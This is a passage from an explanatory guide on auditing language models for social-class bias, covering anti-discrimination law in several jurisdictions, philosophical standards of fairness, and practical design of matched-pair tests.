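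### Mobley v. Workday

The American case most relevant to language models is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley and three other job-seekers allege that its tools discriminated against them and similar applicants on grounds including race, age and disability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC backed Mobley early in the case, citing its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted. In 2025 the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim.

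The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. The California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, even if the employers who used the tool are not. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, the state's law may also protect applicants who live elsewhere.

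The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and screen people out on that basis. A similar argument could link class signals to race. That argument would still depend on a protected characteristic, so the case is unlikely to help someone who was turned down for a job only because of a modest background.

### Social origin in European and international law

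European and international texts do mention class, though mostly in rules that bind governments. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on any ground, including "social origin", "property" and "birth". The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. In *Egenberger* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to rely on Article 21 against a private employer that had required church membership, but an EU directive already covered religion at work. No directive covers social origin, so an applicant rejected by a private company for having working-class parents probably could not rely on the Charter in the same way.

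Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also bans discrimination based on social origin, property or birth, but only in relation to the Convention's other rights. People bring cases under the Convention against states, so a job applicant would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them from the employer. A later protocol extends the ban to any right in national law, but fewer than half of the Convention's members have ratified it.

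Convention 111 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in 1958, comes closest to covering class origin as an auditor would test it. It requires governments to pursue equal opportunity in employment without distinctions based on "social origin", among other grounds. The ILO's expert committee reads "social origin" as covering cases where a person's class, occupational group or caste determines their future at work. More than 170 countries have ratified the convention, but the United States has not. Individuals generally can't sue an employer under it, and Britain, for example, ratified it without banning discrimination based on social origin in its own law.

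### Places with their own rules on class

France has some of the most specific rules. Article L1132-1 of its Labour Code forbids employers to reject a candidate because of their place of residence (added in 2014) or particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation (added in 2016), if the employer knows of the vulnerability or can see it. The article also lists surnames, so it directly covers two of the signals in Bravo and colleagues' Chilean experiment, surname and place of residence. It is less clear whether the article protects a financially comfortable applicant with poor parents. It lists "origin", but French lawyers usually take that to mean ethnic or national origin.

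Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms forbids discrimination based on "social condition", and it binds private employers. Tribunals have interpreted the term to mean a person's standing in society, based mainly on income, occupation and education, and have included how others perceive that standing. Most successful claims have come from people on low incomes or welfare. Someone who grew up poor but is now well off would have a harder case, although the inclusion of perceived standing might help if an employer treated the person as lower class.

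Class is not one of the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act 2010. A class gap can still be indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, if it puts people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. Separately, the socio-economic duty in Section 1 of the Act requires certain public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, and the government elected in 2024 promised to bring it into force in England. A council that planned to use a language model to allocate services might need to consider class under this duty, but the duty does not bind private employers or allow individuals to sue.

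Irish employment law prohibits discrimination on nine grounds, which do not include class. Since 2017, members of parliament have proposed bills to add disadvantaged socio-economic status, which would cover poverty, source of income, address and family background. This ground would protect class origin more clearly than the French or Quebec rules do, but only for people from disadvantaged backgrounds.

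### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to select job applicants, decide school and university admissions or assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take suitable measures against them. The article sets no numerical limit comparable to the four-fifths rule.

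The Act does not mention class bias. But the Charter's fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination by social origin, so a developer arguably has to look for class bias, even though no EU directive forbids private employers from practising it. Regulators and courts have yet to settle the point, and they will have to wait because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and admissions, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

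### What a matched-pair audit would prove

A matched-pair audit can show that a class signal changes a model's decision, but not how common that signal is among real applicants or how that varies by race. Disparate impact claims under American law normally depend on those facts, so an auditor also needs records of actual applicants.

| Rule | Is class itself a ground? | Value of a matched-pair class audit |
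|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | No | Useful if the class effect differs by sex or race |
| Title VII, disparate impact | No | Helps identify the practice that causes a gap; selection rates by race or sex are still necessary |
| Illinois ZIP-code rule | No | Pairs that differ only in ZIP code show that the model uses it, but not that it stands in for race |
| New York City bias audit | No | Does not replace the required ratios by sex and race |
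| California regulations | No | Can count as bias testing if it also examines protected groups |
| France, Labour Code | Partly | Strong evidence if the pair differs only in address, surname or visible poverty |
| Quebec Charter | Yes, mainly current position | Strong evidence if the signal concerns income, occupation or education |
| Britain, Equality Act | No | Supports a claim of indirect discrimination alongside data on race or sex |
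| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Arguably | Can form part of a developer's record of testing for bias |

The audit can also help with the last step of an American disparate-impact claim. If the model chooses equally good candidates when class signals are removed from the applications, the employer has an alternative that may reduce the gap. To show that the candidates are equally good, the auditor would need to measure how well they perform, which a test on fictitious applicants can't do.

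French law is unusually favourable to this kind of evidence. Under Article 225-3-1 of the Criminal Code, proven discrimination is an offence even if the person applied only to expose it. That provision concerns real people's applications, so it may not cover invented résumés an auditor submits to a model. In a civil case, a candidate need only present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then justify the decision.

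An audit for use in court should test the employer's actual system, with the same instructions and settings, because a different prompt may produce a different gap. It should also change one class signal at a time. If it changed several together, as Rivera and Tilcsik did, a French court could not tell whether the model had reacted to the surname, which the Labour Code protects, or to an interest in polo, which it doesn't.

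## Deciding what difference would be unacceptable

Because few laws forbid class bias as such, an auditor usually has to judge a gap by a moral standard. The auditor should choose that standard before collecting data, because the design of the test depends on it. For example, an auditor who wants identical grades to count equally would fault a model for considering the school's name, but one who thinks a university should make allowances for weak schools would not. The standard also determines whether a gap in favour of poorer applicants is a fault, and how small a gap the test must detect.

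An auditor who chooses a standard after seeing the results can pick one the model meets. More data won't settle a disagreement about standards. A lawsuit accusing Harvard of discriminating against Asian applicants relied almost entirely on statistical evidence, but Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argued in *What's the Point of Parity?* that the central dispute was over what counts as discrimination, not over what the statistics proved.

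### Equal treatment of identical applications

The simplest standard is that a model should give the same answer to two applications that differ only in a class signal. This is a version of formal equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes several versions. The weakest forbid only legal barriers and open exclusion, stronger ones also forbid nepotism and direct discrimination, and a meritocratic version adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the place.

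Under equal treatment, a gap in either direction is a fault. *The Case for Symmetry in Antidiscrimination Law* (Schoenbaum, 2017) calls a law symmetrical if it protects people on both sides of a trait. American employment law is symmetrical about race, but the federal law on age discrimination protects only workers aged 40 and over. An auditor who applies equal treatment to class takes the symmetrical view.

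The philosopher Bernard Williams made a classic objection to equal treatment as a sufficient standard in 1962. He imagined a society that had always recruited its prestigious warriors from rich families, then opened the competition to everyone and chose the strongest. Rich families still supplied all the warriors, because the poor were too undernourished to compete. A defender of equal treatment can reply that the selectors rejected the poor for being weak, which is a legitimate reason, and that the remedy is to feed them. This reply is partly persuasive for hiring models, which can't change how applicants grew up. But under that standard, a model could pass a matched-résumé test while recommending almost nobody from a poor family.

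It can also be hard to say what counts as merit, because some qualifications depend on how other people react to the applicant. A comedy club can reasonably hire people its audience finds funny, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a restaurant owner whose racist customers would stay away if he hired a waiter from a minority group. The polish that the hiring managers in Thomas's study saw in applicants with highbrow tastes falls between these cases, so an auditor has to decide whether to treat it as a qualification.

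### Rawls: the class a person is born into

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a principle of fair equality of opportunity, which requires jobs to be open to everyone on merit. It also requires that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin".

A matched-pair test checks only whether a model judges applicants on merit. It compares two people with the same record, while Rawls compares two people with the same talent and motivation, whose records may differ because one of them went to a better school. A model could therefore treat every matched pair equally in a society that falls far short of Rawls's principle.

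Class affects how far people develop their talents and how hard they try. If Rawls means developed talent, children of rich parents keep an advantage that came from their class. If he means native talent, it is hard to measure and seems an odd basis for selection, since a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball is hardly qualified for the team.

One reply is that employers should select on developed ability while governments give everyone a fair chance to develop it. Rawls accepted that any society with families would provide that chance only imperfectly. On this reading, his principle and equal treatment both set a hiring model's target gap at zero, but meeting that target is only a small part of what fairness requires.

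### Roemer: compensating for circumstances

The economist John Roemer (2002) puts more weight on what people can control. In *Equality of opportunity*, he separates effort from circumstances, which are things people can't control or that society chooses not to hold them responsible for. People with the same circumstances form a "type". Opportunities are equal when people who try equally hard do equally well, whatever their type.

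Circumstances also affect how hard people try, so Roemer measures effort by comparing each person only with others of the same type. Suppose effort scores are spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. A score of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. By Roemer's measure, a disadvantaged person with that score has tried much harder than an advantaged person with the same score. If exam grades work in the same way, two applicants of different types with identical grades have not made the same effort.

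Formally, let v<sub>t</sub>(p, φ) be the outcome under policy φ for someone of type t whose effort ranks at p within that type, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Roemer's policy maximises

∫₀¹ min<sub>t</sub> v<sub>t</sub>(p, φ) dp.

Under this rule, the best policy is the one with the highest average outcome across ranks of effort, counting only the worst-off type at each rank.

The result can be very unequal treatment. Roemer and Julian Betts calculated the school spending that would have equalised earning prospects for young American men who were at secondary school in the late 1960s. With an average budget of $2,500 per pupil, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on those whose parents had the least education and $1,110 on those whose parents had the most. Even this would have reduced Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth only from 38.1 to 35.3 percent, so a standard based on class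 can't replace one based on race.

Roemer also applies his approach to medical care in an essay for Boston Review. He imagines that the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker has smoked for 30 years and the median white female professor of that age for eight. If society pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, he argues, it should pay for the steelworker's too, because each has behaved typically for their circumstances. A medical model would fail this standard if it recommended less treatment for the steelworker because his longer history of smoking made him seem more to blame.

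Roemer argues, against sceptics, that policy doesn't need an exact line between circumstances and effort. Few people would blame a child for having poorly educated parents, and compensating for that alone would justify large changes. This argument is more convincing for public spending than for a single application, because Roemer concedes that his method can't distinguish effort from luck. One lower-class applicant's good grades may owe more to an inspiring teacher than to unusual effort.

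### What makes discrimination wrong

Other philosophers start with the wrong that discrimination does to people. For Deborah Hellman, discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* explains that an act demeans someone when it expresses that they have a lower moral status and comes from someone with power over them.

In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) apply Hellman's account to class. They cite interviews with graduates of elite Indian universities, who sensed that employers looked unfavourably on poorer family backgrounds. They argue that screening on that basis implies that qualified people do not belong in a professional setting. They also describe a patient in a scruffy jacket whose doctor looked more closely at the file only after learning that the patient was a professor.

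Hellman's account suits language models in that an auditor need not decide whether a model has intentions, because the meaning of an act depends on how a well-placed observer would interpret it. Critics object that a demeaning meaning does not matter by itself. For example, a tourist who unknowingly uses a foreign slur seems to do wrong only if the word hurts someone or the tourist was careless. One reply is that demeaning treatment itself harms people by denying them recognition of who they are. It is harder to see how this would harm an applicant who never learns why a model marked them down.

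Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can keep their group in a lower social position, deny them something they need to participate in society as equals, or force them to treat a trait as a disadvantage whenever they make a decision. For example, a graduate might leave a mentoring scheme for first-generation students off a résumé because they fear seeming working-class. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, objects that the last of these, a loss of freedom, is not a distinct reason to oppose discrimination. Moreau argues that each wrong can occur without the others.

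If discrimination is wrong because it harms people, even small gaps matter, since many minor decisions can add up to a serious disadvantage for people who are already badly off. But some discrimination seems wrong even when it harms nobody, such as a sexist dismissal that happens to lead the woman to a better job. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain standard cases, and that no single account is likely to be enough. All three accounts give an auditor more reason to worry about a gap against poorer applicants than about the same gap against richer ones, but none sets a numerical limit.

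### Counterfactual fairness

The computer scientists Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. By their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. This is usually more demanding than a matched-pair test, which changes only the signal of group membership, because it also changes everything that membership causes. If a cleaner's daughter with three Bs would have got three As as a surgeon's daughter, a counterfactually fair model would give her the same score it would have given her as a surgeon's daughter with three As.

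The philosopher Lily Hu argues that this kind of reasoning may be circular. An auditor who imagines the same person with a different background must decide what else would stay the same, and that decision may depend on what the auditor already considers class discrimination. Suppose a model penalises a regional accent. It will show a class effect if the imagined person's accent changes with their background, but not if the accent stays the same. An auditor can't avoid this choice, but stating it in advance at least lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

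Ordinary matched pairs have a related problem. If a model would reject someone for their class and also for their weak grades, changing only the class signal doesn't change the decision, so the test misses the bias. Including some borderline applicants reduces this risk.

### Doing no worse than human decision-makers

A firm might accept a model that is no more biased than the recruiters it replaces. If those are the only two options, choosing the less biased one reduces harm. But recruiters can be so biased that a model meets this standard and is still very biased itself. A model with a 14-point gap between higher- and lower-class men, for example, would be an improvement on the law firms in Rivera and Tilcsik's experiment. One model may also screen applicants for many employers, so someone it undervalues could lose out at all of them.

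These are good reasons not to call such a model fair, but the comparison can still help a firm decide whether to switch. The firm would need to test its own recruiters on the same applications, because results for other employers vary too much, as the American and Chilean experiments show.

### When a model favours poorer applicants

Some language models have favoured lower-class applicants over higher-class ones with equal records. There are two main arguments that this could be fair, and they justify different allowances.

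One argument for preferring applicants from weaker schools is that it can make selection more accurate. Good schools can raise pupils' grades without raising their underlying ability as much. If two applicants for a mathematics degree have the same grades, the one from the weaker school may well be the better mathematician by the end of the course. A university that prefers this applicant is still choosing on merit, but estimating it better than it could from grades alone.

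The other argument, compensation, applies even if the better-taught applicant really is better at mathematics. A university might still admit the applicant from a poorer background because the earlier competition was unfair, or to encourage others from similar backgrounds to apply. That sacrifices some merit in this decision to make people's overall chances fairer.

British universities already make such allowances through contextual admissions. They consider grades alongside facts such as the applicant's school, neighbourhood, time in care or eligibility for free school meals, and may ask for lower grades as a result. The University of Bristol, for example, has made offers up to two grades below its standard ones.

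The evidence supports the accuracy argument for some of these facts but not others. The Higher Education Funding Council for England reported in 2014 that students from state schools tended to get better degrees than students from independent schools with the same A-level grades. But students from disadvantaged neighbourhoods tended to do worse than others with the same grades. An allowance for neighbourhood therefore seems to depend on the compensation argument.

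Richer applicants can object that they did not choose their parents either. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen think a ban on class discrimination could still permit help for the poor. A law could expressly allow redistribution, as the Indian and South African constitutions allow affirmative action, or it could protect only disadvantaged people, much as disability law does. Both approaches are workable in law, but they won't persuade a richer applicant who narrowly misses a place.

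Another objection is that inferring ability from background is profiling, much like marking someone down for living in a poor area. Universities can reduce this problem by using verified facts about the applicant instead of guessing from a surname or hobby. They can also check whether the students they admit do as well as expected.

Employers usually have weaker grounds for an allowance than universities. A university will teach its students for years, so it has good reason to consider potential, while an employer filling an experienced post needs someone who can do the job soon. A university place also affects many later opportunities, which makes an unfair rejection especially harmful. Universities can compare the entry grades and degree results of thousands of students, but few employers have similar data by class.

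The contrast is less sharp for graduate training schemes, which also select for potential. Work experience isn't always a neutral measure of merit. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that poorer applicants often can't afford unpaid internships. An employer who gives internships less weight may be reading the résumé more accurately.

An allowance for disadvantage is easiest to defend when an institution has chosen it openly, can explain the reason for it and has checked its size. A hiring model meets none of these conditions if it favours applicants with lower-class surnames without being instructed to. An auditor should count that as a fault, though a less serious one than an equal gap against people who already face more obstacles. In admissions, the auditor should compare the model with the university's own policy. If the policy is to make allowances for applicants from weak schools,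 a model that gives the same grades the same weight regardless of school is not following it.

### Judging one result by each standard

Suppose a firm tests a model on 1,000 matched pairs of résumés, and the model invites 300 of the higher-class versions and 250 of the lower-class ones. The ratio of the invitation rates is 0.83, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule if the rule covered social class, even though it invites the lower-class versions 5 percentage points less often.

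These totals do not show how many individual decisions depended on class. Assume the model gives the same answers when the test is repeated. If it invited both versions in 240 pairs, it invited only the higher-class version in 60 pairs and only the lower-class version in 10, so the class signal changed 70 decisions. If it invited both versions in 200 pairs, those numbers are 100 and 50, so the signal changed 150 decisions. The gap is 5 points in both cases, even though class changed more than twice as many decisions in the second.

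The table assumes that the gap is too large to be due to chance.

| Standard | 300 higher-class and 250 lower-class invitations | If the figures were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Fails | Fails equally |
| Rawls | Fails, because jobs are not open on merit | Also fails on merit, though it may offset some earlier disadvantage |
| Roemer | Fails by more than 5 points if an equal record took the poorer applicant more effort | May pass if the allowance is the right size |
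| Hellman, Moreau and harm-based accounts | Probably wrong, especially if the model's comments suggest that poorer people don't belong | Much less likely to be wrong |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails, probably by more than 5 points if class also affected the applicants' records | May pass if a poorer background weakened the record |
| No worse than humans | Passes only if the firm's recruiters have at least as large a gap | Depends on the recruiters in the same way |

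### From a standard to a number

No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, so even an auditor who believes in strictly equal treatment needs a smallest difference of concern, the smallest gap that would count as unacceptable. One way to choose it is to work out how many interviews and jobs the affected applicants would lose. If the firm receives 10,000 applications a year from lower-class applicants, each percentage point means 100 fewer interviews for them. If one interview in five leads to a job, it also means 20 fewer jobs. The firm might decide that a loss of 100 interviews a year would be unacceptable, which sets the limit at 1 point. Its 5-point gap would mean 500 fewer interviews and 100 fewer jobs a year.

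An auditor who prefers to start from a ratio can convert it into percentage points by subtracting it from 1 and multiplying the result by the favoured group's expected invitation rate. If that rate is 30 percent, the four-fifths rule gives a limit of 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, and a stricter ratio of 0.95 gives 1.5 points. The firm's model would pass under the 6-point limit, but that limit is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. Regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide which cases deserve attention, not to measure how much unequal treatment is tolerable.

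If the firm is comparing the model with its human recruiters, the limit depends on the recruiters' own gap. If they show a gap of 4 points on the same applications, the firm might require the model's gap to be below 2 points, so that switching to the model at least halves the bias. Because the recruiters' gap is only an estimate, it would be safer to calculate the limit from the lower end of its plausible range.

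If an allowance is justified, the target gap is no longer zero. Suppose a university's data support a 3-point advantage for poorer applicants with the same grades, and the auditor will accept a deviation of less than 1 point in either direction. The model should then favour poorer applicants by between 2 and 4 points, and a model with no gap would fail.

The limit should be tighter when mistakes are more serious. If a medical model has a gap of 1 percentage point between classes in how often it tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance, about one in a hundred patients in the disadvantaged class misses that advice because of class. An auditor might reasonably set the limit for this case at a tenth of a point.

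The auditor should record the limit and the reasons for it before running the test. A tighter limit requires more pairs, so the auditor will be tempted to relax it to fit the budget. It is better to keep the 1-point limit and report that the test was too small to rule out a gap of that size.

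## Setting up the test: the decision, the system and the prompt

After setting a smallest difference of concern, an auditor can design a test to detect it by choosing which decision to ask for, which system to test, and which versions of an application to compare. These choices can determine the result. In experiments on race and gender, the same model has shown a gap of several percentage points or none at all, depending on the details in the prompt and the form of the answer.

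### The decision

It is usually best to ask the model for the same form of answer that the real system produces, because a bias can show up in one form but not in another.

A numerical score can reveal a preference too slight to change a yes-or-no decision. But applicants lose out only if the difference moves them across the employer's cut-off, and the gap between groups can depend on where that cut-off is. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were almost equal. There were too few applicants for precise estimates, but an auditor should report the gap at the employer's own cut-off as well as the average score.

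A yes-or-no answer is closer to what the applicant experiences, but it reveals little about bias if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 620 versions of 20 résumés. Most of the versions hinted at an ethnic background. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions could not show a gap between groups. Every résumé met all the mandatory requirements for the job, and weaker résumés would have made a better test.

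Ranking a batch of applicants avoids this problem, because the model has to place some applicants below others. It suits an employer with only a few interviews to offer. However, a ranking doesn't show how much higher the model rated one applicant than the next, and each applicant's position depends on who else is in the batch.

Asking the model to choose between two applicants is riskier. Chen and Xiao also did this, both with and without the option of declaring a tie. Without it, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and comparisons with résumés that suggested an Anglo background gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared. A tie option can also hide a real but slight preference, so this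 result alone would not show that the models were unbiased. But the models also scored each résumé separately, and any general effect of ethnic background on those scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

Free text is the natural output to test when people ask a model for advice. It can reveal things a score would miss, such as condescension or a tendency to recommend cheaper options to someone who seems poor. But it is hard to measure, so the auditor needs to decide in advance what to count, such as whether the reply suggests seeing a doctor. The people counting should not know which version of the case produced each reply.

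### The system

A test of a model on its own with a short prompt shows only how that model responds to that prompt. An employer's tool adds its own instructions, a job advertisement and perhaps a step that deletes names. A recruiter may then read the output. Any of these can create or remove a gap between social classes.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much such details matter. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage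 points. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

When Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, gaps of similar size remained in the three commercial models they tested, so those phrases don't seem to explain the result. The cause is still unclear. They did not test class, so an auditor can't use their results to predict which class a realistic prompt would favour. The auditor can conclude only that a bare prompt may miss a gap.

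Context does not always matter this much. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the name of a racially diverse Texas school district with that of a mostly white one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5's preferences hardly changed. Their prompt included a job description, a résumé and an interview transcript, so it may already have been realistic enough.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who both work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied this wording in tests of six open-weight models. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities like assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, and "communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. An auditor should therefore use several of the employer's real advertisements.

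If the tool redacts applications, the auditor should add the class signal before redaction and then check what remains. If the signal is a surname and redaction deletes it, the model receives two identical texts, and the test cannot show how it responds to other signals. Chen and Xiao's résumés had no names and all listed English as the only language, but the models still identified the intended ethnic background about 76 percent of the time from activities and interests. Activities and interests are also among the main signals of class on a résumé, so deleting names is unlikely to hide class.

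When a recruiter makes the final decision, the auditor should record both the model's output and the recruiter's choice. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the recruiter corrected the model's bias, followed it or added to it. Each recruiter should see only one version of an application, since people notice duplicates.

Outside auditors often cannot access the employer's tool. They can still test the underlying model, but they should present the result as a finding about the model and their own prompt. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a recruitment model for bias by gender, ethnicity and origin, recommends that employers also test their tools on real applicant data.

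### Higher class, lower class and a blind version

The main comparison is between the higher-class and lower-class versions of the same application. Adding a blind version, with no class signal, helps show where a gap comes from. Suppose a model invites 30 percent of higher-class applications and 25 percent of lower-class ones. If it also invites 30 percent of the blind applications, it is penalising signs of a lower-class background. If it invites 25 percent of them, it is rewarding signs of a privileged one. Making the tool ignore hobbies like sailing might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

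A blind version should replace the class signal with something neutral rather than just delete it. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between a résumé with a section of additional information and the same résumé without it, the models chose the one with the section 64.8 percent of the time, even though the section hinted at no ethnic group. A blind résumé with no hobbies might similarly do badly just because it is shorter.

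No version is completely blind, because a model may infer a class even when the application doesn't suggest one. If it treats every office worker as middle class, the blind version is in effect a middle-class version. The auditor can check for this by asking the model, in a separate request, what class background it infers from the application.

### A worked template: teaching applications in Texas

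Gaebler and colleagues' study is a good model for adapting the correspondence design to language models. They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications to a large school district, kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and converted everything to text, including the interviews. Real applications have the gaps, odd phrasing and uneven quality that invented ones tend to lack.

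They then removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and any details that might contradict a new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408. They gave each version one of twenty names strongly associated with its group. They also assigned it one of three similar Texas universities at random, regardless of race or gender, so that the university could not explain a gap between groups.

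In the prompt, the researchers gave the duties of a teacher and asked for a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then ratings of professionalism, experience and fit, and finally a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The main analysis used only the recommendation. The researchers asked for the rest because models tend to give better answers when they first work through a task in writing.

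The final version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), again found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Its *Supplemental Material* lists 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and converts the differences in ratings into differences in hiring rates. These were a few percentage points, and were largest when only candidates with the highest ratings were hired. Gaps of that size would matter to an employer that had set a limit of 1 percentage point on the difference in hiring rates.

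To adapt this design for class, an auditor would keep the name and university the same and vary a class signal instead. They would also have to remove clues to class from the original applications. An applicant who mentions in an interview that she was the first in her family to attend university would not pass as someone from a rich family. Class clues are harder to find than pronouns, so this step would probably take longer than it did in Texas.

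### SocioEval and the limits of explicit labels

A much simpler approach is to name the classes and ask the model to choose. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 prompts, made by filling 40 question templates with every pair from four classes: working, middle, upper-middle and upper. One template asks whether, for example, an upper-class or a working-class person should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing.

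The researchers ran the prompts on 13 models and had two people classify each answer as biased or unbiased. The rate of biased answers ranged from 0.42 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (1 of 240 answers) to 33.75 percent for a small Mistral model (81 of 240). It also varied by subject, from 0.26 percent for criminality to 25.13 percent for lifestyle and living standards.

These rates are hard to interpret as class bias. The prompts ask for one of two people but give no qualifications, so there is no good basis for choosing either. Kumar and colleagues count a refusal as unbiased and a plain choice of either class as biased. A model can score well by declining to answer, and Anthropic's models refused more than 80 percent of the time. A real hiring tool has to assess applications, so a model that refuses these questions might still mark down a working-class applicant when given full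 résumés. The rates also don't show which class the models favored.

The prompts also never present the two classes in reverse order, since forty templates multiplied by six pairs already gives all 240. A model that always picked the first person named would have a bias rate of 100 percent without preferring any class.

The highest rate for any pair, 18.92 percent, was for upper against upper-middle class, which are adjacent. The rate for upper against working class was 10.58 percent. These figures do not support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that bias is strongest between distant classes, which they reach by calling upper and upper-middle an extreme pair. Perhaps the models chose more often when neither option was disadvantaged. The paper also reports that indirect markers such as occupation and neighbourhood draw biased answers without triggering refusals. That may be true, but the prompts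 it describes name only the classes.

Explicit labels can make a model look fairer than it is. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. A third version left this information out, to show when a person's identity changed the decision. With the puzzle, the rate at which identity turned a decision against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, while the rate at which it turned one in their favour rose by 0.9 points.

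The shift remained when the researchers counted only the correctly solved cases, so misreading the puzzle does not explain it. They argue that distraction alone would have moved both rates together. This is reasonable, but the version without identities also had no puzzle, so the puzzle itself may have had some effect. In three of the models, the shift went the other way. The study did not cover class, but its results are a good reason not to rely on labels like "working-class" alone.

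### Order, wording and chance

Order effects are easy to mistake for class bias. Suppose the higher-class applicant comes first in all 100 pairs and the model picks the first applicant 80 times, which looks like a preference for the higher class. If the auditor swaps the order and the model then picks the lower-class applicant 80 times, it was responding to position. Every pairwise test should use both orders, and a ranking test should shuffle the applicants. The order of the answer options can matter too, so the prompt should sometimes list "no" before "yes".

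Comparing the gap across prompts that mean the same thing shows how much the wording matters. Gaebler and colleagues made four variants of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back, which turned "teacher" into "educator", for example. The gaps varied only slightly more than chance would explain. Karvonen and Marks's results were less stable. They averaged over four anti-bias instructions, but the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. An auditor who tries several prompts should report the results for all of them, since it would be easy to pick the prompt with the most or least striking result.

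Models also give different answers to the same prompt, because they normally choose their words partly at random. In early trials, Gaebler and colleagues found that this moved an applicant's rating by around half a point on the five-point scale, several times the differences they hoped to detect. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes answers more repeatable, but the employer's tool may not use that setting. Auditors can instead run each prompt several times, which affects how many cases the audit needs.

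### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may decline to assess someone or reply in a form the software can't read. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, the most advanced models almost never did either, but Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave unusable answers in nearly a quarter of cases. Shafiei and colleagues left one model out of their bias results because it failed to give a valid answer 91.3 percent of the time.

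Dropping applications that the model refuses to assess can reverse a result. Suppose a model assesses all 100 higher-class applications and invites 50 applicants, but assesses only 80 of the 100 lower-class applications and invites 45. The lower-class invitation rate is 56 percent of assessed applications but 45 percent of all applications, while the higher-class rate is 50 percent on both measures. The right measure depends on what the real system does after a refusal. If it rejects the applicant, the auditor should count the refusal as a rejection. If it passes the application to a recruiter, the auditor should count the recruiter's decision. Either way, the auditor should report the refusal rate separately for each version.

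### Step-by-step reasoning

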